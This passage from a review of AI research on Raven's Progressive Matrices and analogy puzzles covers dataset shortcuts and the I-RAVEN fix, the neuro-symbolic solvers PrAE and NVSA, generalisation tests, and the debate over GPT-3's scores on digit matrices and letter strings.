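| 3×3 grid | Up to nine figures | 80% | 28% | 50% |
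| Left-right | One figure on each side | 86% | 7% | 66% |
| Up-down | One figure above another | 82% | 6% | 67% |
| Out-in center | One figure inside another | 86% | 8% | 69% |
| Out-in grid | A grid of figures inside another figure | 82% | 11% | 60% |
| All | | 84% | 15% | 60% |

The students found panels with a single central figure easiest. The ResNet did better on panels with two separate figures, which suggests that it was not solving the puzzles the way people do. Without the tree module, the ResNet got 53%, about six points lower than with it. WReN, the best network on PGM, scored barely above chance overall and below chance on several layouts.

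Zhang and colleagues suggest that WReN is suited to the grid-like panels that make up most of PGM and not to panels with independent parts. WReN's higher scores on the two grid layouts fit this. But WReN also trained on only 42,000 puzzles, about a twenty-ninth as many as in PGM, and STSN's drop from 98% to 53% makes it plausible that the smaller training set caused much of WReN's drop in accuracy. The two datasets differ in both size and variety, so comparing them can't show which mattered more.

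The tree descriptions made the task trivial for a simple search program. Zhang and colleagues gave it the description of each panel and the list of possible rules. It counted how many rules each option satisfied, picked the option with the most, and solved every puzzle. Like the hand-written programs of the 1960s to 1990s, it was given the contents of the images and the rules, which left little to solve.

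Naming the rules had helped WReN on PGM but did not help on RAVEN. WReN's score there didn't change, and the score of the ResNet with the tree module fell from 60% to 21%. Zhang and colleagues also trained this ResNet on one layout and tested it on others. After training only on single central figures, it scored 52% on that layout and between 35% and 40% on the three layouts with two separate figures. They took this as a sign that it had some ability, "though weak", to combine what it had learned.

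### Analogies between one attribute and another

Psychologists use "analogy" to mean more than rules that hold within a single grid. In Gentner's theory, a relation must carry over between things that have little else in common. Hill, Santoro and colleagues (2019), the same five researchers who had made PGM, built puzzles that test this more directly in *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure*.

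Each puzzle has a source row of three panels, a target row with two panels, and four options for the target's third panel. The source row follows one of four relations (progression, OR, AND or XOR) in one attribute, and the solver has to pick the option that makes the target row follow the same relation, often in a different attribute. For example, if the number of shapes rises along the source row, the lines in the target row might have to get darker.

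Hill and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the three wrong options. Suppose the source row follows XOR in its line types. If the first target panel has dots at the top and left, and the second has dots at the left and right, the correct answer has dots at the top and right.

In "normal" training, the program picks the wrong options at random, so they might show one dot at the bottom or dots in every corner. Dots at the top and right may then be the only option that completes any rule, so a network can pick it without looking at the source row.

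When a model is trained by contrast, every wrong option completes the target row under some other relation. One option has dots at the top, left and right, which fits OR, and another has only the left dot, which fits AND. Since every option fits the target row under some relation, only the source row can be used to identify XOR as the right one.

Hill and colleagues confirmed the shortcut by hiding the source row from a network. After long training with random wrong options, it got 97% right. With contrasting options, it got 32%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The network can't have been making analogies, because it never saw the first half of them. Similarly, RoBERTa could answer SAT analogies above chance with half of each word pair hidden.

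They then tested whether networks could solve kinds of puzzle they had not seen in training, using 600,000 training puzzles in each condition. Seven attributes can serve as source or target, and the first test used pairings of these that had been left out of training. When the test options were contrasting, a network trained on contrasting options got 83% of these puzzles right, compared with 58% for one trained normally. In another experiment, line type and shape colour never served as targets in training, and the scores were about 80% and 60%. The gap was widest on values between those seen in training, at 93% against 45%. For values outside the training range, a network trained on both kinds of option got 62%, compared with 43% after normal training.

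The researchers concluded that the choice of data was critical, rather than an elaborate architecture (how a network's parts connect). They tested four architectures on new pairings, with a mix of both kinds of wrong option.

| Network | Trained with random options | Trained by contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Image network followed by a recurrent network, which reads the panels in order | 79% | 90% |
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 82% |
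| Parallel ResNet-50 | 75% | 89% |
| WReN | 72% | 95% |

Training by contrast improved every architecture's score, by 13 points on average, and made the results more consistent. Across retrainings of the same network from different random weights, the standard deviation of its score was 9 to 21 points under normal training and about 2 points under contrast. Architecture still mattered when the wrong options were good. The four networks' scores under contrast spanned 13 points, as much as the average gain from changing the options, and WReN went from last to first. The results support a narrower version of the conclusion, that poor wrong options hide the differences between architectures and that a simple network with good ones can beat a specialised network with poor ones.

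A drawback of training by contrast is that a designer must know the rules to write options that follow the wrong ones. Hill and colleagues tried to avoid this in a version that used lists of whole numbers instead of pictures, with relations such as the minimum, maximum or sum. A network scored 89% on new pairings when trained with hand-designed options, but only 25%, no better than guessing, when trained with random ones. The score was 77% when they generated many random options and trained only on those the network rated most likely to be correct, and 62% when they trained a second network to generate confusing options.

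Hill and colleagues present their work as drawing on both sides of the older dispute about analogy. Contrastive training pushes a network to compare relations and ignore surface features, in line with Gentner's theory. The parts of the network that handle perception and comparison learn together, which is closer to the view of Hofstadter's group. Hill and colleagues propose that a relation such as "on" has one abstract meaning, which people adapt to a plate on a table or a picture on a wall. Their networks adapted four relations to new attributes, but only in simple drawings of shapes and lines, so the results are far from showing how people understand "on". The experiments are evidence against the view that neural networks can't in principle apply a relation beyond the cases they trained on.

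### Practice that no person gets

The teams made different claims about what their datasets measure. Zhang and colleagues wrote that Raven's matrices lie "directly at the center of human intelligence", citing Carpenter and colleagues. The test is considered central because of correlations among people, which give no reason to expect that a network good at matrices would be good at related tests. Barrett and colleagues made the more modest claim that networks could learn to reason abstractly from pixels, "with important caveats".

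Barrett and colleagues' main caveat was that too much practice can invalidate an intelligence test, even for people, because test-takers learn tricks that work only on that test. A network trained on PGM gets far more practice than any person could. Someone who spent one minute on each of the 1.2 million training puzzles would need 20,000 hours, or almost seven years of eight-hour days with no days off. The researchers therefore called the network's task "a very different problem" from the one people face, and thought it would be misleading to publish a human score beside the network's. In their informal tests, people with a lot of experience could score above 80%, while newcomers often could not answer all the questions.

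The amount of practice does not by itself make the comparison worthless. A person takes a first matrix test after years of seeing, counting and comparing things, while WReN begins with random weights and must learn even what a circle looks like from the puzzles. Some of the 1.2 million examples make up for that missing experience. A more useful test is whether the practice carries over to unfamiliar material, and Barrett and colleagues built the seven harder splits to measure this. WReN had learned to recombine rules, but the rules were not general enough to apply to any attribute. A person would probably do better on those splits, but Barrett and colleagues did not test this.

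Zhang and colleagues kept RAVEN small because they feared that a dataset as large and uniform as PGM might make a network that had merely fitted the data look as if it could reason. They acknowledged that comparing networks with students was still "an unfair situation", since the networks trained intensively and the students did not. In 2019 this strengthened their point, because the networks lost despite the advantage. The same advantage would weaken any later claim that a network had beaten people by scoring more than 84%.

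Stabinger and colleagues argue that when networks seem to solve tasks about relations, flaws in the datasets make it hard to tell whether they learned the relation. The pictures in the puzzles are also much alike, which makes it easier for a network to succeed without learning anything general. *V-PROM*, by Teney, Wang and colleagues (2020), uses matrices made from photographs instead. The best network in their study solved 51% of these, and the one in *Slot Abstractors* later solved 68%.

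Many researchers who used PGM left out the tests meant to address the objection about practice. Małkiński and Mańdziuk found that only 9 of the 32 methods they compared had scores on all eight splits, partly because training on 1.2 million puzzles eight times takes a lot of computation. Most of the others had scores only on the neutral split, or on the neutral split and one or two more. In their view, a neutral score shows mainly that a network has learned what a matrix puzzle is.

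## A flaw in the answer sets and what followed, 2019 to 2026

In 2019 a network called CoPINet, from the team that had made RAVEN, solved 91% of the RAVEN test puzzles, seven points more than the college students had. Sheng Hu and coworkers then trained CoPINet on the eight answer options alone, without the grids. It solved 94%, according to the survey by Małkiński and Mańdziuk.

### How the options give the answer away

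RAVEN's program made each wrong option by changing one randomly chosen attribute of the correct answer. Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues explain the consequence in *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2022). Suppose the answer is a large black square, and of the seven wrong options, two change its shape, two its size and three its colour. Most of the eight options are then square, most are large and most are black, so a solver can find the answer by taking the most common value of each attribute, without looking at the rest of the puzzle.

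| Option | Size | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | large | black | circle |
| 2 | small | black | square |
| 3 | large | white | square |
| 4 | large | black | square |
| 5 | large | pale grey | square |
| 6 | medium | black | square |
| 7 | large | black | triangle |
| 8 | large | dark grey | square |

Six of the eight options are large, six are square and five are black. A solver that picks the most common value of each attribute gets a large black square, which is option 4, without looking at the grid.

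The flaw arises because test writers sensibly want distractors that are near misses. If every distractor is a near miss of the same answer, that answer has the most in common with the other options. The earlier puzzle whose answer is three squares has the same weakness if its distractors are two squares and three circles, because "three" and "square" each appear twice among the options.

Networks can learn this shortcut on their own, because counting common features is easier to learn than finding rules. Even a plain ResNet trained only on the answer options solved 72% of the RAVEN puzzles, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The same kind of test on PGM had given 22%, so RAVEN's options revealed much more about the correct answer.

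CoPINet's design probably made the shortcut easier to find. One of its modules highlights how each option differs from a summary of the others. Several teams built in such comparisons because psychologists had found that contrasting right and wrong answers helps people solve problems. In RAVEN, though, the correct option is the one that differs least from the rest, so comparing the options is enough to find it. WReN scores each option without access to the others, so it couldn't take the shortcut. Its 15% on RAVEN had looked like a plain failure because it was compared with the scores of networks that could.

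### Repairing the options

Hu and coworkers kept RAVEN's grids and replaced its answer sets. They named the result I-RAVEN, for "impartial RAVEN", and built the new options with what they called an attribute bisection tree. The idea is to split on one attribute at a time. Starting from the large black square, a program might:

1. pick size, and add a small black square, which makes two options
2. pick colour, and add a white copy of each, which makes four
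3. pick shape, and add a circle to match each square, which makes eight

The final options are split evenly between large and small, black and white, and squares and circles, so the options alone give no reason to prefer any of them. On I-RAVEN, the accuracy of models given only the options fell to 12% for ResNet and 14% for CoPINet, about what guessing would give.

Scores also changed for networks that were given the grid. The table's figures come from Małkiński and Mańdziuk, except the one for DCNet, which comes from Hersche and colleagues. DCNet is a 2021 network with a comparison module much like CoPINet's. SCL is the Scattering Compositional Learner, which Wu, Grosse and colleagues (2020) introduced in *The Scattering Compositional Learner*.

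| Network | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| CoPINet, options only | 94% | 14% |
| ResNet, options only | 72% | 12% |
| DCNet | 94% | 49% |
| CoPINet | 91% | 46% |
| ResNet | 53% | 40% |
| WReN | 15% | 24% |
| SCL | 92% | 95% |

The two networks that compare options with one another each scored about 45 points lower on the repaired set than on the original. WReN and SCL, which place one option at a time in the empty cell and score the result, did slightly better.

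The new options probably explain the small gains. A solver might work out the rules for size and shape but not for colour. In the flawed set above, four options are large squares, so a guess among them is right a quarter of the time. In the repaired set only two are, so the guess is right half the time. The repair removed a shortcut but also made the puzzles a little easier for a solver who knows only some of the rules. A score on I-RAVEN isn't quite comparable with the students' 84%, because the students chose from the original options.

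The team behind MRNet made a second repaired version, RAVEN-FAIR, which fixed the flaw less thoroughly than I-RAVEN. A ResNet trained only on the answer options scored 17% on RAVEN-FAIR and 12.5% on I-RAVEN. Małkiński and Mańdziuk therefore recommend I-RAVEN, and most later work uses it.

### PrAE, which predicts the missing figure first

A solver that works out the missing figure before it considers the options does not use the shortcut. FAIRAVEN worked that way in 1990, and Koch and colleagues had people build the figure for a similar reason. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) took the same approach in *Abstract Spatial-Temporal Reasoning via Probabilistic Abduction and Execution*. Their program, PrAE, is a neuro-symbolic solver, in which a neural network reads the image and an explicit rule-based component reasons over the result. All four researchers had also worked on RAVEN. PrAE handles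 each attribute separately. Here is how it would treat the number of figures in a grid whose rows contain 1, 2 and 3 figures, then 1, 3 and 4, then 2, 3 and a gap.

1. **Look for figures.** A small image network examines each region of each panel. It estimates the probability that the region contains a figure and, if so, the probabilities of each shape, size and colour.
2. **Describe the panel.** The program combines the regions. If two regions have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 of containing a figure, the panel has two figures with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and one figure with probability 0.26. The program discards the remaining 0.02, for an empty panel, and rescales the others.
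3. **Score the rules.** For each rule on its list, PrAE adds up the probabilities of every set of values that would obey it. Suppose the network is certain about all the panels except the last two in the middle row. It gives the true numbers, 3 and 4, a probability of 0.8 each, and gives 0.2 to one figure fewer. Under the rule that the first two numbers add up to the third, the row could be 1, 3, 4 (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or 1, 2, 3 (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), for a total of 0.68. Under the rule that the number rises by one, only 1, 2, 3 works, for a total of 0.04. If these were the only two rules, addition would have a probability of 94%.
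4. **Apply the best rule.** Two plus three is five, so the missing panel should have five figures. When the third row is uncertain too, the program adds up the ways of reaching each total. For example, it can reach four as 1 + 3, 2 + 2 or 3 + 1.
5. **Compare with the options.** The program measures how far its predicted probabilities are from those for each option, adds up the distances over all the attributes and picks the closest option.

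Most of the evidence for a rule comes from the two complete rows, but the third step uses all eight panels. A rule is rejected if the two figures given in the last row could not fit it.

Only the image network has weights to train. Its training data includes the right answer and the name of the rule behind each attribute, but no labels for shapes or colours. Zhang and colleagues found that it had trouble learning from the answers alone. They trained it in three stages, first to detect whether a figure is present, then to recognise its attributes, and finally to do everything together.

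PrAE and the networks it was compared with were trained on one layout, the two-by-two grid, and then tested on all seven. PrAE averaged 77% on I-RAVEN and 65% on RAVEN. CoPINet averaged 23% on I-RAVEN and 53% on RAVEN, and the best of the other networks reached 29% on I-RAVEN. PrAE's result is better evidence of general skill than a high score on familiar layouts, because the other networks had mostly learned what the pictures in one layout look like. But PrAE's results were uneven, with 97% when one figure stood above another and 46% on the three-by-three grid.

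Separating perception from reasoning helped the researchers find out why. On RAVEN, the image network recognised figure sizes with about 71% accuracy in both two-by-two and three-by-three grids, but PrAE identified the size rule correctly in 90% of two-by-two puzzles and only 65% of three-by-three ones. A three-by-three panel can hold up to nine figures, and small uncertainties about each figure add up to a large uncertainty about the panel. WReN's earlier failures on darker or larger shapes could not be diagnosed this way.

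### NVSA and the cost of searching

Adding up every combination of values takes a long time. In a three-by-three grid there are 511 ways to place at least one figure, and a rule that assigns three fixed arrangements to each row has about 265 million versions. PrAE skipped some combinations to save time. When Hersche and colleagues made it check them all, it took 10.7 days to solve 2,000 puzzles, even though they gave it the correct attributes.

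Their own solver, NVSA, replaces this search with arithmetic on vectors, which are long lists of numbers. It gives every attribute value a random vector of 512 entries, each +1 or −1. To describe a black square, it multiplies the vectors for "black" and "square" entry by entry, and to describe a panel with several figures, it adds their vectors. Multiplying the vectors records which attributes belong together, an old difficulty for neural networks. If a network only switches on "red", "blue", "square" and "triangle", its state doesn't show whether the square is the red one. The product of "red" and "square" is unlike the product of "red" and "triangle", so NVSA's vectors do show which shape is red.

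For the rules, NVSA uses a different set of vectors, in which combining the vectors for 1 and 3 gives the vector for 4. The program can then test addition by combining the first two cells and checking whether the result resembles the third. It does this for all the possible values of the cells at once. On the 2,000 puzzles this took 63 minutes, about 244 times faster than the full search, with almost the same accuracy (96.9% against 97.5%).

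NVSA averaged 87.7% on RAVEN and 88.1% on I-RAVEN when it processed the images itself, although it had trained only on RAVEN. Its accuracy did not drop on I-RAVEN because it predicts the missing figure before comparing options. When the researchers also gave it labels for shape, size, colour and position during training, it reached 98.5% on RAVEN and 99.0% on I-RAVEN.

Training with labels raised NVSA's accuracy from 88% to 99% entirely by improving its recognition of the panels, because its reasoning component has no trainable weights. With labels, its image network described 99.8% of panels without a mistake. The RAVEN team's simple search program had already solved every puzzle when given the panels' contents and the rules, so NVSA's 99% mainly shows that it could recognize what was in the panels.

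The system's image recognition also had limits that its score does not reflect. In a separate test, Hersche and colleagues trained the image network without certain combinations of values, such as some shapes in some positions, and then showed it those combinations. The standard version could not recognise them, but a modified version got up to 72% right.

### High scores from networks that learn the rules

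Other researchers relied on training and gave their networks no list of rules. Jahrens and Martinetz (2020), in *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks*, modified WReN and raised its score on PGM's neutral split from 62.6% to 98.0%, without training it to name the rules. The table shows how much each successive change contributed.

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| WReN as published | 62.6% |
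| Penalise large weights, instead of switching off random units during training | 82.3% |
| Compare the panels in three rounds instead of one | 84.3% |
| Represent each pixel's brightness by 20 numbers instead of one | 96.4% |
| Use a different method for adjusting the weights | 98.0% |

WReN adds the results of all its comparisons into a single list. The new network keeps a separate total for each panel, describing how that panel relates to the others, and then compares these descriptions. The extra rounds of comparison helped mostly with XOR, WReN's weakest relation, but added only two points overall. Most of the improvement came from better training and a better way of representing shades of grey, which suggests that WReN's main weaknesses on these puzzles had little to do with reasoning. Training took about 240 passes through 1.2 million puzzles.

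Jahrens and Martinetz then tried the same network on two of PGM's harder splits. It scored 57.8% on interpolation, compared with WReN's 64.4%, and 14.9% on extrapolation, compared with WReN's 17.2%. On puzzles like those it was trained on, it had beaten WReN by 35 points. Jahrens and Martinetz had tuned their settings for the neutral split, and they left open whether settings chosen for the other splits would do better.

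SCL shows the same gap with only about 137,000 weights, roughly a ninth as many as WReN. It divides its description of a panel into groups of numbers and applies one small network to every group, which encourages different groups to represent different attributes. Małkiński and Mańdziuk judge it the best network overall. They report that on the PGM split that reserves shape colour for the test, SCL solved 96.9% of new puzzles of the familiar kind but 12.7% of the test puzzles, which is no better than guessing. Of the nine methods with scores on all eight splits, the best averaged 47.3%.

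High scores can also depend on details of training. Wu and colleagues' network has a published score of 95% on I-RAVEN, but it averaged 84% when Hersche and colleagues trained a separate copy for each layout. Each copy was trained on 6,000 puzzles instead of 42,000, which may account for much of the difference.

### Figures first, then relations

PrAE needs a figure's attributes to be specified in advance. The network in *Slot Abstractors* learns to find the figures without that information. It has a fixed number of "slots", each a list of numbers, that compete for parts of the image. It is trained without labels to reconstruct the picture from all the slots together. This is easiest when each slot specialises, so each tends to end up describing a single object.

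The network then separates what an object looks like from where it is. It compares the appearances of objects in pairs, but passes on only the results, attached to the objects' positions. For example, later layers receive the information that the top-left object matches the bottom-right one, but not that both are squares. A rule learned from squares should therefore apply to shapes that were not in the training data. Researchers call this restriction a relational bottleneck. It resembles Gentner's proposal that analogy discards attributes and keeps relations.

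The design may explain why this network did better than its rivals on PGM's extrapolation split. It is less clear why the network did little better than guessing when a rule applied to shape colour for the first time. One possible reason is that the network still has to learn which features to compare, and no rule in training required it to compare shape colours.

In *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci (2026) keep the slots but replace the comparisons with tables of yes-or-no answers. Their network converts each number in a slot into a row of bits that record which of several thresholds the number exceeds, then looks up the relation between two objects in a table that all pairs share. They report results competitive with the best earlier networks on tests with unfamiliar objects, using up to 52% fewer weights. They still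 describe the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar puzzles as one of the field's central problems.

### Leaving a rule out

PGM's harder splits mostly change which attribute a familiar rule applies to. A harsher test removes a rule from training entirely. Li (2025), in *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices*, did this with I-RAVEN, first removing every puzzle with a progression from training and then also every puzzle with an arithmetic rule. Li trained CoPINet and DCNet on the pictures, and trained a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) from scratch on the puzzles written as lists of numbers. The table gives accuracy on the rules that remained in training and on those removed.

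| Network | One rule removed: remaining | One rule removed: missing | Two rules removed: remaining | Two rules removed: missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer on text | 93% | 47% | 93% | 31% |
| CoPINet | 58% | 30% | 73% | 16% |
| DCNet | 57% | 36% | 77% | 24% |

The transformer's 47% is well above the 12.5% expected from guessing, but it doesn't show that the network worked out half of the progressions. In the layout with one central figure, it predicted 97% of the individual values in the missing panel correctly but chose the right option only 45% of the time. Li explains that options often differ in just one or two values, so a single mistake can lead to the wrong choice. But I-RAVEN's balanced options also help the network's score, because a solver that gets every attribute right except one is left with about two candidates and would be right about half the time by guessing between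 them.

Because the transformer received the panels as numbers, trouble processing images can't explain its drop. The rule left out of its training puzzles was simple: a value goes up or down by the same amount each time. People know progressions long before they take a matrix test, so the idea would be familiar even if their practice puzzles left it out. Li's result is therefore a fair measure of what the network learned from its puzzles but a less fair comparison with people.

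### What the list of rules contributes

Li's problem does not arise for PrAE and NVSA, because their designers wrote the rules into them. Hersche and colleagues report that NVSA did far better than CoPINet on I-RAVEN puzzles that paired a rule with an attribute in a combination absent from training, such as a constant shape after training on constant sizes and colours. But NVSA's built-in list already included the rule for every attribute, so the new puzzles contained no pairing that it lacked.

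The lists also come from the same source as the puzzles. Carpenter and colleagues sorted Raven's rules into types, the RAVEN team built a generator from those types, and PrAE's designers took the list of possible rules as given. A near-perfect score therefore shows that the solver can read simple figures and tell a handful of known rules apart, but not that it can handle a rule outside the list. Suppose the three rows contain 1, 3, 1; 2, 5, 2; and 4, 1 and a gap. Most people would notice that the outer cells match and answer four. PrAE has no such rule and would have to pick the closest fit from the ones it has.

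Carpenter and colleagues had defended writing the rules into their programs, but Zhang and colleagues list built-in rules as one of PrAE's limits. They write that an ideal method would find the hidden rules itself. They also write that people seem to solve matrices with knowledge gained elsewhere, while current systems need training on the matrices task itself.

Later solvers rely less on a fixed list of rules. In *Systematic Abductive Reasoning via Diverse Relation Representations in Vector-symbolic Architecture*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace the separate rules for numbers with one general formula. In ordinary arithmetic, it amounts to *a*·*x* + *b*·*y* + *c*·*z* = *r*, where *x*, *y* and *z* are the values in a row, and *a*, *b*, *c* and *r* must be the same for every row.

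| Rule | *a*, *b*, *c* | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| The first two values add up to the third | 1, 1, −1 | 0 |
| The value rises by one from the first cell to the second | −1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Every row has the same three values | 1, 1, 1 | their total |

The solver has to find the four numbers that fit the puzzle. The formula can also express the rule that the outer cells match, using multipliers of 1, 0 and −1. A second formula handles logical rules such as AND and XOR. This makes the solver more flexible, but someone still chose the attributes and limited the rules to sums or simple logic. A rule about whether two figures touch, of the kind Bongard liked, would fit neither formula.

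A solver called ARLC goes further and learns its rules from examples, within a general template. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, report that it solved 98.6% of I-RAVEN puzzles from descriptions of the panels, and 88.0% on a harder version with longer rows, wider ranges of values and simulated uncertainty about those values. Its accuracy fell much less than the networks' did on PGM's harder splits. However, the harder version extends familiar kinds of rule and doesn't introduce new ones.

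Networks trained on a generator's puzzles raise a similar question, even without a written list. After enough examples, a network may have learned the generator's rules, attributes and regularities, including any flaw in its answer sets. Eren and colleagues warn that scoring such a network on more puzzles from the same source risks mistaking skill at one task for generalisation. SCL's scores of 96.9% and 12.7% are a clear example, since both came from the same network after the same training.

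None of these solvers could attempt a word analogy, because they represent only the attributes of figures. But Hersche and colleagues used NVSA's vectors to solve picture analogies of the form A is to B as C is to D. The program combines the vectors for A and B to extract the relation between them, then applies it to C, much as word2vec does with "king" and "queen".

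## Matrices rewritten as text and the dispute over GPT-3, 2022 to 2024

Language models could already attempt word analogies, and they can attempt a matrix too if someone rewrites it as text. The puzzle of circles, squares and triangles, for example, can be written in digits. The first digit in each cell gives the number of figures, and the second stands for the shape (5 for a circle, 9 for a square, 7 for a triangle).

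| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 5 | 2 9 | 3 7 |
| Row 2 | 1 9 | 2 7 | 3 5 |
| Row 3 | 1 7 | 2 5 | ? |

The answer is 3 9, or three squares. The rules have not changed. The first digit rises by one along each row, and every row has the same three second digits. But the solver no longer has to find the figures, count them or realise that number and shape vary separately, because each attribute has its own place in the cell. In 1990, FAIRAVEN also relied on people to describe the cells.

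### The Digit Matrices

The psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu built a large set of such puzzles, the Digit Matrices, for *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They wanted a test that used the same kinds of rule as Raven's standard test but could not have been in GPT-3's training text. The table gives a simple example of each rule, with slashes between rows.

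| Rule | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (here down the columns) | 5, 1, 9 / 5, 1, 9 / 5, 1, ? | 9 |
| Distribution of three | 6, 2, 4 / 2, 4, 6 / 4, 6, ? | 2 |
| Progression, by one or two | 3, 5, 7 / 1, 3, 5 / 5, 7, ? | 9 |
| OR | 1, 3, 1 3 / 5, 6, 5 6 / 2, 4, ? | 2 4 |
| AND | 2 9, 9 5, 9 / 2 7, 7 4, 7 / 2 3, 3 6, ? | 3 |
| XOR | 2 7, 2 5, 7 5 / 2 5, 8 2, 5 8 / 7 5, 5 8, ? | 7 8 |

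A puzzle can combine several of the first three rules, each controlling one position in the cell, as in the puzzle whose answer is 3 9. The OR, AND and XOR puzzles have one rule each. In some, the matching digits keep the same position from cell to cell, and in others the program shuffles them.

Forty students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) each solved 32 puzzles, one of every subtype, after reading instructions and seeing one easy example. For each puzzle, they wrote down an answer and then chose one from eight options. GPT-3 got no instructions or example. The researchers gave it the text of the grid, with brackets around each cell, up to the opening bracket of the last one, and took what it wrote before closing the bracket as its answer. For the multiple-choice version, they added each option to the grid in turn and took the one to which GPT-3 gave the highest probability.

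GPT-3 beat the students' average on every type of puzzle. Webb and colleagues compared their odds of success, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. GPT-3's odds were 1.88 times the students' when writing an answer and 6.27 times when choosing one. On a puzzle that half the students solved, GPT-3 would have about a 65% chance of writing the right answer and an 86% chance of choosing it. Some students did better than GPT-3, and one solved every puzzle.

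The students and GPT-3 also tended to do poorly on the same types of puzzle, with scores that correlated at .39 across the 32 subtypes. Three features that make analogies harder for people also made them harder for GPT-3, but the effects on GPT-3 were much larger. The table converts the reported odds ratios into percentages for a solver who starts at 90%.

| Feature that makes the puzzle harder | People | GPT-3 |
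|---|---|---|
| One of two rules is a progression | 79% | 39% |
| A three-rule puzzle has one more distinct rule | 85% | 69% |
| The digits in a logic puzzle are shuffled | 82% | 35% |

Webb and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign of a human-like process. The effects go in the same direction for people and GPT-3, but shuffling a few digits barely affects people's scores and would cut GPT-3's by more than half. A correlation of .39 also means that the students' scores leave about 85% of the variation in GPT-3's scores across subtypes unexplained.

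To find out whether replacing pictures with digits had changed the test, the researchers compared their students' results with those of 80 people who had taken Raven's original picture test for an earlier study. Error rates were very similar on puzzles with one rule, two rules and logic rules. Raven's standard test has no puzzles with three rules. The researchers concluded that the two tests probably involve the same core reasoning, even though one needs no vision.

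As with Wang and Su's generated puzzles, similar error rates don't show that two tests measure the same ability, and in this study separate groups took them. Hodel and West (2023) report in *Response*, a short reply to the study, that Melanie Mitchell, who had worked on Copycat with Hofstadter, doubted that the tests were even similarly difficult.

### Letters, words and stories

Webb and colleagues also gave GPT-3 letter-string analogies of the kind Copycat solved. The harder problems combined up to three complications, such as doubling every letter, reversing the order or putting an x between letters. GPT-3's odds of a right answer were 1.76 times those of 57 students, mostly because of its lead on the simplest problems. GPT-3's pattern of difficulty was closer to the students' than it had been for matrices, with a correlation of .70.

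GPT-3's score fell when the researchers left out the opening line "Let's try to complete the pattern" or wrote the problem as an ordinary sentence, but it stayed within the range of the students' scores. GPT-3 could also apply a change in letters to words, as in "if abc changes to abd, what does cold, cool, warm change to?", where the answer is "cold, cool, hot".

On word analogies, GPT-3 did as well as people or better on two sets of questions and scored above the estimated student average on the SAT questions. On a fourth set, it scored slightly below the 241 people who had answered the questions. Like them, it did worse when the two pairs of words were far apart in meaning.

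The students clearly did better than GPT-3 on story analogies. In these problems, taken from earlier work by Gentner's group, the solver had to choose which of two stories was a better analogy to a third. In one set, a mule suspects that some pears are rotten and wants to check, but can't reach them. The right match is a girl who suspects that some records are bad and wants to buy them to check, but can't afford them. In the wrong match, she wants the records, can't afford them and then decides that they are probably boring. The two stories about the girl share most of their events but differ in what causes what. When the characters and objects differed from those in the original story, as they do here, the researchers could not distinguish GPT-3's choices from guessing. Fifteen of the 54 students got every story right. In an initial test, GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.

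De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) independently repeated part of the study with Mixtral-8x7B, a model that anyone can download. They confirmed the effects on digit matrices and stories, so the matrix result was not unique to GPT-3. Unlike GPT-3, however, Mixtral did not beat people on letter strings.

### From a score on digits to a general ability

Webb and colleagues took GPT-3's success on the Digit Matrices as evidence that "it has acquired core capabilities underlying analogy". They based this on the finding that people's scores on verbal, visual and mathematical analogies are correlated. The evidence for this argument differs from part to part.

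| Part of the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| People who do well on one kind of analogy tend to do well on the others | Correlations in people, such as those of about .5 between matrices and word analogies |
| One core ability produces those correlations | Plausible, but shared schooling and other causes could also contribute |
| Digit matrices use that ability in people | Similar average scores on digits and pictures, from separate groups |
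| GPT-3 solves digit matrices as well as students do | The experiment |
| GPT-3 solves them by using the same ability | A partly similar pattern of difficulty, and otherwise an assumption |

The human data are relevant to the first three rows but can't support the last, because the correlation describes how people differ from one another and doesn't cover GPT-3. If GPT-3 had learned to continue patterns from the tables, number lists and computer code in its training text, that skill might be enough to solve a digit grid but useless for stories about pears and records. Because the Digit Matrices were new, GPT-3 couldn't have memorized the answers, but it could still have had this kind of practice.

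Webb and colleagues tested GPT-3 on several kinds of analogy, which gave them a better reason to think its ability was general than a correlation among people would have. Its success on word analogies, for example, was direct evidence that it could do them. But it was weak on distant stories, which shows that strength on matrices did not guarantee strength on every kind of analogy.

They were also cautious about how GPT-3 solved the matrices. People break a hard matrix into small problems because their memory is limited, but GPT-3 might take in the whole grid at once. They called its ability "fundamentally parasitic on natural human intelligence" because it learned from human-written text, which is full of analogies.

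More recent work has again drawn conclusions about general ability from text puzzles. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* argues that fluid intelligence, by definition, doesn't depend on the form of the material, so text and picture matrices measure the same thing. But a definition of fluid intelligence can't settle whether a particular set of puzzles measures it, in people or in models.

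*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, which uses the Digit Matrices as its main example, describes ways to get stronger evidence than a similar score. Researchers could look for the rules of a grid in the model's internal numbers, or check whether a reasoning model writes more before answering the puzzles that take people longer. They could also compare many models to find which features are necessary for human-like results. Each approach relies on a different assumption about how the model corresponds to a person, and that assumption may be wrong. For example, a long chain of written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer.

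### Shuffled alphabets

Hodel and West suspected that GPT-3 had seen letter-string problems before. Several websites discuss them, as Webb and colleagues had acknowledged to their reviewers. So Hodel and West shuffled the alphabet, gave GPT-3 the new order and asked for the same kinds of change. In some problems, they also increased the step between letters from one position to two.

- One part of the shuffled alphabet runs k w b f z t, and a later part runs q a h v g m.
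- If q a h v changes to q a h m, what does k w b f change to?

In this alphabet, m comes two places after v. The letter two places after f is t, so the answer is k w b t.

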